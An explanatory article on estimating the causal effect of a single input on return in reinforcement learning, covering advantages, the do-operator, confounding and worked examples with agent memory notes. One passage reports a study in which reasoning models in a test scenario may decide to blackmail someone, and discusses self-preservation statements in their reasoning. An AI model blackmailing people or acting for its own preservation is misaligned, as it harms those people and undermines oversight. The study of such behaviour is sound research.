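# Estimating the effect of a single input on long-run return in reinforcement learning, and why correlation with reward can mislead

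## Background: return, credit and causal models

In reinforcement learning, a computer program learns to make a series of decisions from numerical rewards. The total reward, called the return, often depends on dozens or thousands of decisions, and the total alone does not show which of them mattered. Estimating the effect of a single input on long-run return means finding out how much one of those decisions, or one piece of information the program received along the way, changed the total. This requires ideas from causal inference, the study of how to tell causes from associations. Causal inference adds to reinforcement learning's vocabulary of policies, states and returns a notation for representing a change to one thing while the rest stays the same.

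### Agents, histories and returns

The program that makes the decisions is the agent, and everything outside it is the environment. At each time step the agent receives an observation, chooses an action and receives a reward, which is a single number. It chooses according to a policy, written π, which gives the probability of each available action in each situation. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Sutton and Barto's standard textbook, describes a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The robot can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or go back and recharge. It earns 1 for every can and loses 3 whenever its battery dies and somebody has to rescue it. Searching on a low battery may find a can now but lead to a rescue later, so the next reward is a poor guide to whether searching was a good choice.

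The return takes in the later consequences as well. From time t onwards it is

Gₜ = Rₜ₊₁ + γRₜ₊₂ + γ²Rₜ₊₃ + …

where R is the reward at each step and γ, the discount rate, is a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards the later they arrive. At γ = 0.9, a reward of 1 ten steps ahead counts for about 0.39. At γ = 1 the return is the plain sum, which suits tasks with a definite end, such as a game or a software repair. Many tasks for language-model agents pay nothing until the end and then 1 for success or 0 for failure, in which case the undiscounted return simply records whether the job got done.

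A state is a description of the situation at one moment. Under the textbook definition, it must include everything about the past that makes a difference to the future. Real agents seldom have such a description, so Murphy (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning*, distinguishes two states. One is the agent's internal state, which the agent updates after each observation and feeds to its policy. The other is the state of the world, which the observations may reveal only in part. For a software agent, the internal state includes the text its language model can currently read, while the world state includes the files on disk and the processes running on the machine. Two runs can have identical transcripts up to some point and still differ in a file the agent never opened.

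*A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues, 2023) uses "history" to mean the sequence of past observations, actions and rewards. For causal questions, the history has to cover everything that came before the input, including the environment's state and the agent's own internal state, because any of it can affect what comes next.

Reinforcement learning has three standard quantities for the return to expect. The value of a state is the average return from that state when the agent follows π:

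V(s) = E[Gₜ | state s at time t]

The action value is the average return when the agent first takes action a and follows π afterwards:

Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | state s and action a at time t]

The advantage is the difference between them:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

Since V(s) averages over the policy's possible actions, a positive advantage means that the action does better than the policy does on average. Values can differ a lot from immediate rewards. In one of the textbook's examples, an agent moves at random over a grid with γ = 0.9. Leaving one square always earns a reward of 10, yet the square's value is only 8.8, because the agent lands near an edge, where it is likely to be penalized for bumping into the wall.

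### The credit assignment problem

Many earlier inputs may contribute to the single outcome of a run. Pignatelli and colleagues trace the problem of dividing credit among them to Marvin Minsky in 1961. In their survey of later work, some researchers describe the problem as measuring how much an action influences future rewards, while others start from an outcome and measure how much earlier choices contributed to it. Pignatelli and colleagues find that researchers agree on the informal idea of credit, but that its mathematical nature remains poorly defined.

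In a small example of theirs, an agent chooses between two actions in each state, and the first action alone determines whether it reaches the end point with a reward of 1. If the policy picks either action with equal probability, the starting state has a value of 0.5. The two first actions have action values of 1 and 0, so their advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. Every later action has an advantage of zero because the outcome is already certain. A good method would therefore credit only the first action, whereas spreading the reward evenly over all the actions of a successful run would also credit later actions that made no difference.

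The calculation is easy here because the tree is small and we know how it works. In most real tasks, runs are long, feedback is late, noisy and rare, and a lucky run looks much like a skilful one. In *From Reasoning to Agentic*, a survey of credit assignment for language models, Zhang (2026) reports that agent runs last from 10 to more than 100 turns, where a turn is one model response plus the environment's reply. In one software repair setup, runs averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens (the word fragments a language model reads and writes). The reward often comes only at the end. Several common training methods assign the same advantage to every token in the run, so a wrong tool call at turn 3 receives the same penalty as dozens of correct actions after it. Zhang calls this approximation crude but workable for shorter runs, and counts 56 methods from January 2024 to July 2026 that try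 to assign credit more precisely.

### What counts as an input

An input is any variable that someone could have set differently at one point in a run. In a hockey match, it could be a player's choice to shoot when a pass was possible. For a coding agent, it could be the result of a search, such as an empty list instead of file names, or a note that a memory system adds to the prompt to remind the agent that an earlier fix failed.

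The agent chooses only the shot. The textbook counts anything the agent cannot change arbitrarily as part of the environment, so the tool's reply belongs to the environment and is not one of the actions in Q(s, a). But a researcher can overwrite the reply before the agent reads it, so it makes sense to ask about the effects of many variables that are not actions.

Recent work on language-model agents defines the input in different ways. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* (2026) treats a run as a sequence of typed steps: model calls, tool calls, retrievals, memory reads or writes, and branches. In *TRACER* (2026), the input is a setting that controls how much of one tool's output stays in the agent's context. *TRACER* tests this setting by restoring that tool's full output while holding the settings for all other tools fixed.

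The input whose effect is being estimated must be defined precisely. Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Causal Memory Policy*, define the utility of a stored memory as the expected result with the memory in the store minus the expected result without it. They point out that a stored memory can affect an answer only if the retrieval system puts it in the prompt. In their experiments, random changes to the store left the retrieved text unchanged 52.2% of the time. Whether a memory is in the store and whether it is in the prompt are therefore different inputs, and adding a memory to the store may have no effect, even if it would help a great deal in the prompt, because it may not be retrieved.

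### Structural causal models and the do-operator

A structural causal model is a set of equations that express each variable as a function of its direct causes and a noise term. Bareinboim, Zhang and Lee (2026), in *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning*, list the model's four parts: background variables whose values come from outside the model, the variables inside it, one function for each inside variable, and a probability distribution over the background variables.

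Take three variables: the situation S that an agent is in, a note N that it may or may not receive, and the success Y of its task. The equations are

```
S <- f_S(U_S)
N <- f_N(S, U_N)
Y <- f_Y(S, N, U_Y)
```

The U terms stand for everything else that plays a part, such as the random draws by which a language model picks its words; they become important for questions about how one particular run would have gone. The arrow in each line means that the right-hand side produces the left-hand side and not the other way round. A causal graph keeps only the information about which variable feeds into which:

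```
      situation
       /     \
      v       v
   note ---> success
```

An arrow in such a graph means only that one variable may influence another. Leaving an arrow out is a stronger claim, because it rules that influence out. For example, the graph has no arrow from success to the note because the note came first.

The do-operator, due to the computer scientist Judea Pearl, expresses what happens when someone sets a variable from outside. To work out do(N = 1), one deletes the equation for N, puts the constant 1 in its place and leaves the other equations as they were. On the graph, this cuts every arrow into the note and keeps every arrow out of it. Schulte and Poupart (2024), in *Why Online Reinforcement Learning is Causal*, show the same operation on probabilities. Without an intervention, the probability of a full set of values is a product with one factor per variable:

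P(s, n, y) = P(s) · P(n | s) · P(y | s, n)

Under do(N = 1), the factor for the note drops out:

P(s, y | do(N = 1)) = P(s) · P(y | s, N = 1)

For example, people who visit a doctor are often ill, so P(ill | visit) is high. But sending people to the doctor does not make them ill, so P(ill | do(visit)) is the ordinary rate of illness.

Bareinboim and colleagues analyze a clinic in the same way. Patients' ages are scaled to be evenly distributed from 0 to 1. The physician gives treatment 1 to patients below 0.8 and treatment 0 to the rest. Under treatment 0, a patient recovers if their age is below 0.4, and under treatment 1, only if it is below a lower threshold, say 0.3. An experimenter who sets the treatment for everyone replaces the physician's rule but doesn't change how patients respond to treatment. So 40% of patients recover under treatment 0 and 30% under treatment 1, whatever rule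 the physician used.

The same scheme extends to a whole run. *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning* (da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues, 2025) uses three equations for each time step. One determines the action from the state and background factors, and the other two determine the reward and the next state from the state, the action and the same background factors. Changing one action can therefore change the next state, which can change the next action, and so on to the end of the run. Because the do-operator replaces only one equation, the agent still responds to the altered situation in its usual way. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* notes that a step can have almost no direct effect on the final decision but a large total effect, purely because it changed what a later step did.

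### A software agent and a memory note

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Remember When It Matters*, built a system at Meta in which one agent does the work and a second manages its memory. At fixed intervals, the memory agent updates its notes, then either adds a short reminder to the working agent's next prompt or adds nothing. On Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, this raised Claude Sonnet 4.5's success rate from 37.6% to 45.9%. The stronger Claude Opus 4.6 gained 2.4 percentage points. These figures are averages for the whole memory system, so they do not show whether any particular reminder helped, and Wu and colleagues warn that unnecessary reminders can do harm.

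They also mention that a memory agent could step in only after tool errors, failed tests or repeated commands, so reminders would appear mostly when the work was going badly. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a software agent halfway through a job is equally likely to be stuck or on track. A memory system shows it a note in 80% of the stuck cases and 20% of the on-track cases. The agent then follows its usual policy until the job ends. The undiscounted return is 1 for success and 0 for failure, so the expected return equals the probability of success.

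| Situation | Share of runs | Note shown | Success without note | Success with note |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 50% | 80% | 20% | 40% |
| On track | 50% | 20% | 80% | 90% |

The situation is part of the history, the note is the input, and the note's absence is the reference value it is compared with. The rest of the run is the continuation. In the causal graph, the "note shown" column describes the arrow from the situation to the note, and the last two columns describe the arrows into success. The intervention do(note shown) would change the 80% and the 20% to 100% and leave every other number in the table unchanged. The situation is a confounder because it influences both the note and success. A log of only notes and outcomes would omit the situation.

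## Defining the effect of one input on return

When the software agent in the note example is stuck, it succeeds 40% of the time with the note and 20% of the time without it, so the note's effect is 0.40 − 0.20 = 0.20. When the job is going well, the effect is 0.90 − 0.80 = 0.10. Each effect compares two ways of continuing from the same point and depends on several choices that are easy to leave unstated.

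### The contrast and its parts

The effect of giving an input X the value x, compared with a reference value x′, is

effect = E[G | h, do(X = x), ρ] − E[G | h, do(X = x′), ρ]

G is the return, h is the history before the input, and ρ (rho) specifies the rules of the continuation: which policy acts after the input, for how long, how the result is scored, and whether the two branches share their random draws. Zhang writes this contrast for units of any size, from a single token to a message between agents, and allows the reference to be a random draw from a stated distribution. Changing any of these parts defines a different quantity, so two studies can report different "credit" for the same tool call and both be correct.

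Both terms are averages over many possible continuations. Using the recorded run's return in place of the first average avoids extra runs but can create a false effect, as Shah (2026) explains in *Causal Agent Replay*. Shah's software takes a failed agent run, draws one step again from the same model, lets everything after it run afresh and compares the results with the recorded outcome. Redrawing an early, irrelevant step also redraws the later step that caused the failure, so the irrelevant step seems to matter. Shah's remedy is to blame the latest step at which a redraw still changes the outcome. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* proves that, in a small artificial chain of four steps, comparing redraws with the recorded outcome gives the decisive step and a step with no connection to the outcome identical scores on every run. Running fresh continuations from the original value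 as well removes the false effect, because the irrelevant step's two averages are then equal.

The choice of unit can hide an effect. If a note contains one helpful line and one misleading line, the whole note may have an effect near zero on return even though each line has a large one.

The history matters in two ways. First, the note's average effect depends on which histories are included. It is 0.15 across all jobs, half of which are stuck, and 0.18 across the jobs where the memory system shows the note, 80% of which are stuck. Second, a history that consists only of text may omit something important. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin sets the state of the environment and also determines which of two actions the agent takes. The text before the action is always the same, and every run earns a reward of 1. In one possible world, action 1 works in both hidden states and action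 0 works in only one, so action 1 is better by 1/2 on average. In another, the roles are reversed. In both worlds the coin always leads the agent to an action that works, so the logs are identical and no analysis of them could recover even the sign of the effect.

The continuation policy matters because a capable agent can recover from mistakes. *Rewarding Progress* (Setlur, Nagpal and colleagues, 2024) scores each step of a mathematical solution by how much it changes the chance that a second model, the "prover", will finish the problem correctly. A very strong prover succeeds after either a correct or an incorrect step, so both score zero. A prover that succeeds only after the correct step gives them different scores.

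The horizon can reverse the sign of an input's effect. In the combinatorial lock task from *Counterfactual Shapley Credit Assignment* (Li, Lee and Bareinboim, 2026), an agent earns 1 by choosing correctly at every position in a chain. At any position, it can instead take a shortcut that ends the run and pays about half as much. With ten positions and γ = 0.99, the correct first action is worse than the shortcut by 0.45 if only the next reward counts. It is better by 0.46 if rewards count to the end of the run and the agent makes no later mistakes. If the agent acts at random after the first step, the correct first action is better by less than 0.001, because almost every such run ends in a later shortcut.

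*Thought Anchors* (2025), a study of which sentences matter in a language model's reasoning, describes a similar problem with cutting the continuation short. One way to test a sentence is to stop the model there and force an answer. But if the model needs a later sentence to get the answer right, every sentence before that one will look unimportant. Letting the model finish reasoning before it answers avoids this.

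The last part is the measure of success. If the score deducted 0.15 for the time the agent spends reading a note, the note's effect would fall to 0.05 on stuck jobs and −0.05 on jobs that are going well. Shah prefers scoring by fixed rules to scoring by an AI judge, whose errors add noise to the outcome.

### A checklist for claims about credit

Zhang turns these parts into a six-field form called the CA-ID Card (for "credit assignment" and "identification"). The right-hand column below shows the card filled in for a hypothetical study of the note.

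| Field | What to declare | Entry for the note |
|---|---|---|
| Unit and estimand | The input, its reference value and the contrast to estimate | The whole note in the prompt, compared with no note |
| Effective state | What the history contains, and whether researchers observed, matched or restored it | Transcript, memory store, files and running processes, all restored |
| Intervention provenance | Whether the changed branch is a real rerun, a matched log or a model's prediction | A real rerun |
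| Downstream protocol | Continuation policy, horizon, scoring and random draws | The agent's usual policy to the end of the job; 1 for success; fresh draws in each branch |
| Support and uncertainty | Whether both values can occur, how many repetitions, how wide an interval | Both occur in both situations; repetitions and target interval fixed in advance |
| Optimization interface | How the number enters training | It does not; the study only measures |

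The "support" field is easy to overlook. If the memory system showed the note on every stuck job, the logs would contain no stuck jobs without the note to compare against, and only an experiment could provide them.

Zhang also sorts evidence into four tiers. The first is reruns from a restored state, because the average difference between properly matched branches is an unbiased estimate of the contrast. The second is comparisons of logged runs under stated assumptions about why some had the input and others did not. The third is "what if" predictions from a model of the environment, and the fourth is proxies such as an AI judge's opinion of a step. Evidence from a lower tier may still be useful for training, but it cannot support a claim that belongs to a higher tier. A completed card also does not guarantee that anyone can estimate the effect.

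### The advantage as a causal effect

A note has an obvious reference value, its absence, but an action usually does not, because the agent has to do something at every step. Doing nothing is not always a neutral choice. *Disentangling causal effects for hierarchical reinforcement learning* (2020) gives the example of an agent that may lose its life if it does nothing while an enemy approaches.

*Direct Advantage Estimation* (Pan, Gürtler and colleagues, 2021) defines the effect of an action by comparing its outcome with what would normally have happened. The definition builds on the Neyman–Rubin model in statistics, where the effect of a treatment is the outcome under that treatment minus the outcome under another. With more than two actions, it is unclear which alternative to compare against, so the paper uses the average outcome over the policy's choices. The effect of action a in state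 s on any quantity Y is then E[Y | s, a] − E[Y | s]. When Y is the return, this becomes Q(s, a) − V(s), the advantage.

Pan and colleagues argue that the advantage isolates an action's contribution better than the action value does. In their example, an agent repeatedly chooses between "up", which earns 1, and "down", which earns 0, and moves to the same next state either way. Suppose ten more steps follow, there is no discounting, and the agent picks each action half of the time. The action values are then 6 for "up" and 5 for "down". If the agent later learns always to go up on the ten remaining steps, the action values rise to 11 and 10, although the present choice is unchanged. The advantages stay at +0.5 and −0.5. More generally, they show that an advantage depends on the later policy only until the action stops affecting future rewards. If each action leads into a completely different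 branch of the task, it may never stop affecting them, and the advantage can be as unstable as the action value.

Pan and colleagues can equate the advantage with a causal effect using ordinary conditional averages, without the do-operator, because they assume that the agent sees the full state and that there are no confounders. When the agent sees less, the advantage still equals the causal effect of its own actions if h contains everything that influenced its choice apart from independent random draws. Zhang's hidden coin violates that condition. A tool's reply may also violate it, because the reply can depend on files that aren't in the transcript.

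Switching to this reference changes more than the size of the note's effect. The memory system shows the note on 80% of stuck jobs, so the expected return of a stuck job is 0.8 × 0.40 + 0.2 × 0.20 = 0.36. The expected return of a job on track is 0.82.

| Situation | Effect compared with no note | Effect compared with the memory system's usual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Stuck | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| On track | 0.10 | 0.08 |

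The note helps more on stuck jobs when compared with no note (the first column). Compared with the memory system's usual choice (the second column), it looks better on jobs that are going well, because the system usually leaves it out of those. The first column is the right one for deciding where notes do the most good.

Li and colleagues object that the advantage can miss an important choice. In their example, an agent's first action takes it to one of two branches. On the "skill" branch, the agent's last action determines whether it earns 1 or 0, while on the "luck" branch a coin toss does. An agent that acts at random averages 0.5 on both branches, so its first action has an advantage of zero whichever branch it takes. Li and colleagues want the first action to get more credit in a successful run on the skill branch. But zero is correct for an agent that will keep acting at random, because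 it cannot exploit the skill branch. Their preferred measure also depends on how the particular run turned out, so it measures something different from the advantage.

### Separating the agent's part from the environment's

A run can succeed in spite of poor choices. Pan and Schölkopf (2024), in *Skill or Luck?*, give the example of two people who buy tickets in a fair lottery. Both chose their numbers equally well, but only one wins. To separate the two sources of variation, they treat the environment's randomness as the choices of an imaginary second agent, "nature". The agent picks an action, and nature then picks the next state. Nature's choices have advantages too:

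B(s, a, s′) = V(s′) − E[V(s′) | s, a]

This is the value of the state that actually followed minus the average value of the states that could have followed. The return of any run then splits exactly:

G = V(s₀) + Σ γᵗ [A(sₜ, aₜ) + γB(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁)]

The first term is the expected return at the start. The A terms are the agent's contribution, or skill, and the B terms are the environment's contribution, or luck. Under the usual policy and transition probabilities, the A terms average zero in each state and the B terms average zero after each action, so neither can include the other's contribution.

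Adding a decision at the start gives the note example two steps. Suppose the software agent writes a plan before half of its jobs. With a plan, 40% of jobs get stuck; without one, 60% do, so half get stuck overall, as before. The plan affects the outcome only by changing this risk. The memory system then decides whether to show the note. For simplicity, the calculation treats the agent and the memory system as a single decision-maker, treats everything after the note as chance, and uses no discounting.

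The expected return at the start is 0.5 × 0.36 + 0.5 × 0.82 = 0.59. After a plan, it is 0.4 × 0.36 + 0.6 × 0.82 = 0.636. Here is a run in which the agent plans, gets stuck anyway, receives the note and succeeds:

| Event | Contribution to return | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Start of the job | 0.590 | Expected return |
| Agent writes a plan | +0.046 | Agent |
| Job gets stuck | −0.276 | Environment |
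| Memory system shows the note | +0.040 | Agent |
| Job succeeds | +0.600 | Environment |
| Total | 1.000 | |

If the job had failed, the last contribution would have been −0.400 and the total would have been 0. The two decisions would still have contributed +0.046 and +0.040, because the job's outcome does not change how good those choices were.

In *Direct Advantage Estimation for Scalable and Sample-efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Schölkopf (2026) make the same split for agents that do not see the full state, replacing the state with the observed history. The environment's part then includes random variation in the reward and in the next observation.

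### DoorKey: one run, two verdicts

Li and colleagues show how much the choice of baseline matters in DoorKey, a small gridworld where the agent has to collect a key, unlock a door and reach a goal in the second room. They take an optimal 13-step run, in which the agent picks up the key at step 3 and opens the door at step 8, and compare its actions with two baseline policies. They divide the credit among the 13 actions using Shapley values, a method from game theory for sharing a total among contributors.

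The first baseline picks actions at random. Credit measured against it is almost uniform across the run, because the agent succeeds only if every step is right, and a random policy is unlikely to get any of them right. Credit tapers off only after the door opens, when even a random agent has some chance of reaching the goal.

The second baseline takes the shortest path toward the goal, without accounting for walls, keys or doors. Against this baseline, the steps after the door get roughly zero credit, because it would have taken them too. The key, the door and the navigation steps in the first room share the credit equally. So walking to the goal mattered compared with random behavior but not with a competent navigator.

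Another possible reference is a fresh draw from the agent's own policy. Once an agent has learned to pick up the key every time, the draw always gives that same action, so picking up the key has an advantage of zero, even though the run would fail without it. *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* warns that when redrawing a step never changes the action, a zero effect is not evidence about the step's influence either way, because no alternative was tried. It recommends reporting the effect together with how often the redraw changed the action.

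### Total and direct effects

In all of these comparisons, the agent can react to the changed input. The result is a total effect, which includes the effects of any differences in later steps that the change causes. A direct effect is the effect on return when the later actions are held at the values they had in the original run.

The artificial chain in *Causal Attribution for Agentic Decisions* shows the difference between total and direct effects. A retrieval step returns 1 or 0 with equal probability, and a later tool call copies that value 90% of the time. The score is the average of the two values. In the recorded run, both values were 1, so the score was 1. Redrawing the retrieval changes it to 0 half of the time. The tool call keeps its original random draw, so it copies the new value, and the score falls to 0 in those cases. The average score drops from 1 to 0.50, so the total effect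 of the original retrieval is 0.50. If the tool call is instead held at 1, the score falls only to 0.50 when the retrieval changes, and the average is 0.75. The direct effect is therefore 0.25, and the other 0.25 of the total effect passes through the tool call.

Holding later actions fixed can create unrealistic runs. After the retrieval changes to 0, the policy would keep the tool call at 1 only one time in ten, so the direct effect applies to a sequence the agent would rarely produce.

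The effect through later actions and the effect with those actions held fixed do not always sum to the total effect. Suppose a patient recovers only if their condition improves and the later treatment also changes. Each change alone has no effect, so the separate effects sum to zero even though the two changes together lead to recovery. Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024), in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, therefore measure the first share by changing only the later actions, and the second by how much the outcome changes when the change in the patient's condition is removed from the fully changed run. They apply this to a simulated case in which a clinician and an AI assistant treat a patient with sepsis and the treatment fails. They estimate that overriding the AI at step 10 and giving vasopressors instead of mechanical ventilation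 would have led to success with a probability of 82%. They attribute 45.6% of this effect to how the clinician and the AI would have acted afterwards, and 54.4% to changes in the patient's condition.

The effect of one sentence in a language model's reasoning is even harder to define because the model may repeat the same idea later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) studied four reasoning models in a test scenario where the model may decide to blackmail someone. They resampled the reasoning from each sentence onwards, 100 times per sentence, and measured how much the distribution of final decisions changed when a different sentence replaced the original. By this measure, all kinds of sentences were about equally important, but the models often restated a removed idea later. When Macar and colleagues counted only continuations in which the idea never returned, sentences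 that laid out a plan had a noticeably larger effect, while statements about self-preservation had almost none.

The first measurement estimates a total effect, because the model can make up for the missing idea. The second is closer to a direct effect but is not one, because the rest of the reasoning can still change, and the continuations in which the idea did not return may differ in other ways from those in which it did.

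Training usually needs the total effect. In the standard policy-gradient formula, which Pan and colleagues restate, the direction in which to adjust the policy is

Σₛ d(s) Σₐ [Q(s, a) − b(s)] ∇π(a | s)

where d(s) reflects how often the agent visits state s, ∇π(a | s) is the change in the policy's settings that makes action a more likely, and b(s) is any baseline that depends only on the state. Q(s, a) includes everything the agent will do after the action, so the bracket is a total effect under the agent's own continuation.

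The choice of baseline matters less here than it did in DoorKey. On a stuck job, a baseline of "no note" gives weights of 0.20 for showing the note and 0 for leaving it out. A baseline of the memory system's usual choice gives 0.04 and −0.16. The two weights differ by 0.20 under either baseline. Making one option more likely makes the other less likely by the same amount, so the average update depends only on this difference and is identical for both baselines. Li and colleagues prove a similar result for their Shapley credits under any baseline policy.

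Using the direct effect instead of the total effect would change the update. For example, opening the file that contains a bug is useful to a software agent only because of the edit that follows. The direct effect holds later actions fixed, so the agent would make the same edit whether or not it had opened the file, and opening it would receive no credit.

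## When correlation with reward gives the wrong answer

An effect, as defined above, is the result of changing the input. Many credit methods instead look at how the return varies with the input across past runs, without changing anything. This correlational credit is easy to compute because it needs only a log of those runs. It equals the true effect in some settings but has the wrong sign in others.

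### Reading credit from recorded runs

The simplest method compares the average return of runs that had the input with the average of runs that did not. *When to Forget* (Simsek, 2026) uses only the first of these averages to score an agent's stored memories. Each memory's score, called Memory Worth, is the share of tasks that succeeded among those on which the system retrieved it. Simsek proves that, under certain assumptions, the score converges to the probability of success given retrieval, and states that this is an association, not an effect. In a simulation that drew 8 of 100 memories at random for each task, the ranking by score had a correlation of 0.89 with the ranking by true usefulness after 10,000 tasks.

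Earlier methods came from work on games and small artificial tasks. Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues (2018), in *RUDDER*, trained a recurrent neural network to predict a run's final return at every step. The credit for a step is the change in the prediction:

creditₜ = predicted returnₜ − predicted returnₜ₋₁

If RUDDER's prediction of the return rises from 0.3 to 0.7 when the agent picks up a key, that step gets a credit of 0.4. RUDDER adds any remaining prediction error at the end, so the credits in a run sum to its actual return and the best policy stays the same, even if the credit goes to the wrong steps. A known weakness, called "explaining away", occurs when later states record earlier actions. The network can then predict the return from those states and give the actions no credit. Arjona-Medina and colleagues counter this by feeding the network the differences between successive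 states, but they still warn of spurious rewards. *Visual Causal-chain Bookmarking* (2026) still compares newer methods with RUDDER.

Raposo, Ritter and colleagues (2021), in *Synthetic Returns for Long-Term Credit Assignment*, used regression instead. Their network predicts the reward at each step as

rₜ ≈ g(sₜ) × [c(s₀) + … + c(sₜ₋₁)] + b(sₜ)

Here b(sₜ) is the part predicted from the current state alone, each c is a weight for an earlier state, and g is a number between 0 and 1 that scales the influence of the earlier states. Raposo and colleagues interpret c(s) as the amount that visiting state s contributes to later reward. They tested this on Key-to-Door, in which an agent spends 15 steps in a room with a key, then 60 steps collecting apples worth 1 each, and finally reaches a door worth 5 that opens only with the key. A standard agent learned to collect the apples but did not reliably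 fetch the key. An agent that received c(s) as an extra reward learned to do both. But if several states predict the same reward, the method does not determine which of them gets the credit. For example, standing beside the key might predict the door reward almost as well as holding it.

REINFORCE, one of the oldest methods for training a policy directly, and GRPO (group relative policy optimization), a common method for language models, give every action in a run the same credit. GRPO attempts the same task several times and gives run j the credit

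Aⱼ = (Rⱼ − group mean) / (group standard deviation + ε)

where Rⱼ is the run's return and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. If two of four runs succeed, the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5, so every token in a successful run gets +1 and every token in a failed run gets −1. *Self-Credit* (2026) notes that other parts of the GRPO formula can make tokens contribute unequally to the update, but not according to what each action did for the outcome. *On the Policy Gradient Foundations of Group Relative Policy Optimization* (2026) states the uniform credit as a theorem for tasks with a reward only at the end.

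### A helpful note that looks harmful

In the running example, the memory system shows its note on 80% of stuck jobs and 20% of jobs on track. A log of notes and outcomes would give these success rates:

| | Share of jobs that are stuck | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Jobs with the note | 80% | 0.8 × 40% + 0.2 × 90% = 50% |
| Jobs without the note | 20% | 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 80% = 68% |

Jobs that received the note succeeded 18 percentage points less often than jobs that didn't, although the note raises success in both situations, and by 15 points on average over all jobs. The comparison is misleading because being stuck both triggers the note and lowers the chance of success. Without any note, the jobs that received one would have succeeded only 32% of the time, against 68% for the others. The note raised their success rate by 18 points, which closed half of that 36-point gap.

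Collecting more data does not help. With 10,000 logged jobs, the estimate would have a standard error of about 1 point, but it would still center on −18.

Managing memory by association would do harm in this example. The agent currently succeeds on 59% of jobs. Dropping the note because of its poor record would lower that to 50%, while showing it on every job would raise it to 65%. Simsek argues that an association can still guide memory management, because favoring memories that accompany success should improve what the system retrieves. But a similar problem occurred in Simsek's own experiments. When task difficulty affected both retrieval and success, the correlation between a memory's score and its true usefulness fell to about −0.33, so better memories tended to score worse. Among hard tasks alone, the correlation was about +0.14, which has the right sign but is weak.

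Splitting the log by situation corrects the estimate of the note's effect. The comparison then gives +20 points among stuck jobs and +10 among jobs on track, which average to the true effect of +15.

Adjusting for a rough indicator of the situation may not be enough to correct the estimate. Suppose the log records only a warning that appears on 80% of stuck jobs and 20% of jobs on track, whether or not the agent gets the note. Splitting the jobs by this warning moves the estimate from −18 to −9 points. The sign is still wrong because, within each group, jobs with a note are more likely to be stuck than jobs without one.

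A learned predictor makes the same error when it lacks the same information. Suppose RUDDER's network predicts 0.59 before the agent gets stuck or stays on track. If the network then receives only whether there is a note, its prediction moves to 0.50 with the note and 0.68 without it, so the credits are −0.09 and +0.09. If it also receives the fact that the job is stuck, its prediction moves to 0.40 with the note and 0.20 without it, so the credits are −0.19 and −0.39. Both are negative because they include the setback of getting stuck, but the difference between them is now +0.20, the note's true effect on stuck jobs.

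*Honest Lying* (2026) tested a real correlation of this kind by experiment. The paper studied Reflexion, an agent that keeps written reflections on its failed attempts, in simulated household tasks. A pattern in the agent's memory correlated with slow solving, but the tasks themselves may have been hard. The researchers reran 16 affected tasks, wiping the memory before each attempt. Two tasks that had taken 7 and 8 attempts now took one. The agent did not solve the other 14 within ten attempts, even without its memory. *Honest Lying* concludes that memory also hurt performance on those harder tasks, but this test cannot establish that, because the agent failed them both with and without memory.

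Confounding can also make an input look more helpful than it is. *Delivered, Not Used* (2026) found 383 runs in which an agent used a memory to good effect. Of these, 260 were on tasks that the agent had solved in all four runs without memory, so a high success rate for those memories would partly reflect easy tasks. The outcome of a single run was also a poor guide to whether a memory had helped, since 89 of the 383 runs failed and 5 of 16 runs with harmful memory use succeeded. In one of the 89 failures, a memory correctly guided part of a repair, but the agent left another error unfixed.

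### When observing and intervening give the same answer

Splitting by situation works because the situation is the only cause of the note apart from chance. Schulte and Poupart prove the general result. If X contains all the direct causes of an action A, then for any outcome Y

P(Y | X = x, do(A = a)) = P(Y | X = x, A = a)

Among cases that share all the causes of the action, the distribution of outcomes is the same whether we observe someone taking the action or make them take it.

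To see why, suppose the log records the situation s but omits some other variable u. The success rate among logged jobs with the note is then

P(y | s, N = 1) = Σᵤ P(u | s) P(N = 1 | s, u) P(y | s, u, N = 1) / Σᵤ P(u | s) P(N = 1 | s, u)

The middle factor in the numerator is the memory system's rule for showing the note. If the rule does not depend on u, this factor is the same in every term and cancels against the denominator, leaving the formula for do(N = 1). If the rule does depend on u, it gives extra weight to the values of u that make the note more likely, which biases the estimate if u also affects success.

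The result is easy to misapply in two ways. The first is to split the jobs by something that happens after the input. The equation can still hold, but it no longer describes the total effect. If the note helps by leading the agent to the right file, comparing only jobs where the agent opened that file would hide much of the benefit.

The other mistake is to overlook missing comparisons. In the clinic example from Bareinboim and colleagues, age alone determines the treatment. The records show recovery rates of 37.5% under treatment 1 and 0% under treatment 0, whereas an experiment would find 30% and 40%. Recording age does not help, because no two patients of the same age received different treatments. Behnam and Wang find a similar gap in memory systems. If the system never retrieves a memory, the usual estimates of its usefulness are near zero instead of undefined, so an untested memory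 looks like a useless one. This happened to 54% of the memories needed to answer questions in one benchmark and 67% in another.

Schulte and Poupart illustrate confounding with a hockey player who shoots only when healthy and close to the goal. A shot scores only if the player is healthy and close and the goalie is not healthy. The player and the goalie each have a 50% chance of being healthy. A coach who cannot see the player's health observes that shots from close range score half of the time, because the player took them only when healthy. But if the coach ordered a shot from close range without knowing the player's health, it would score only a quarter of the time. The error also affects estimates of long-run return. For a policy that shoots half of the time when close, the observed probabilities imply a return of 1/3, twice the correct value of 1/6.

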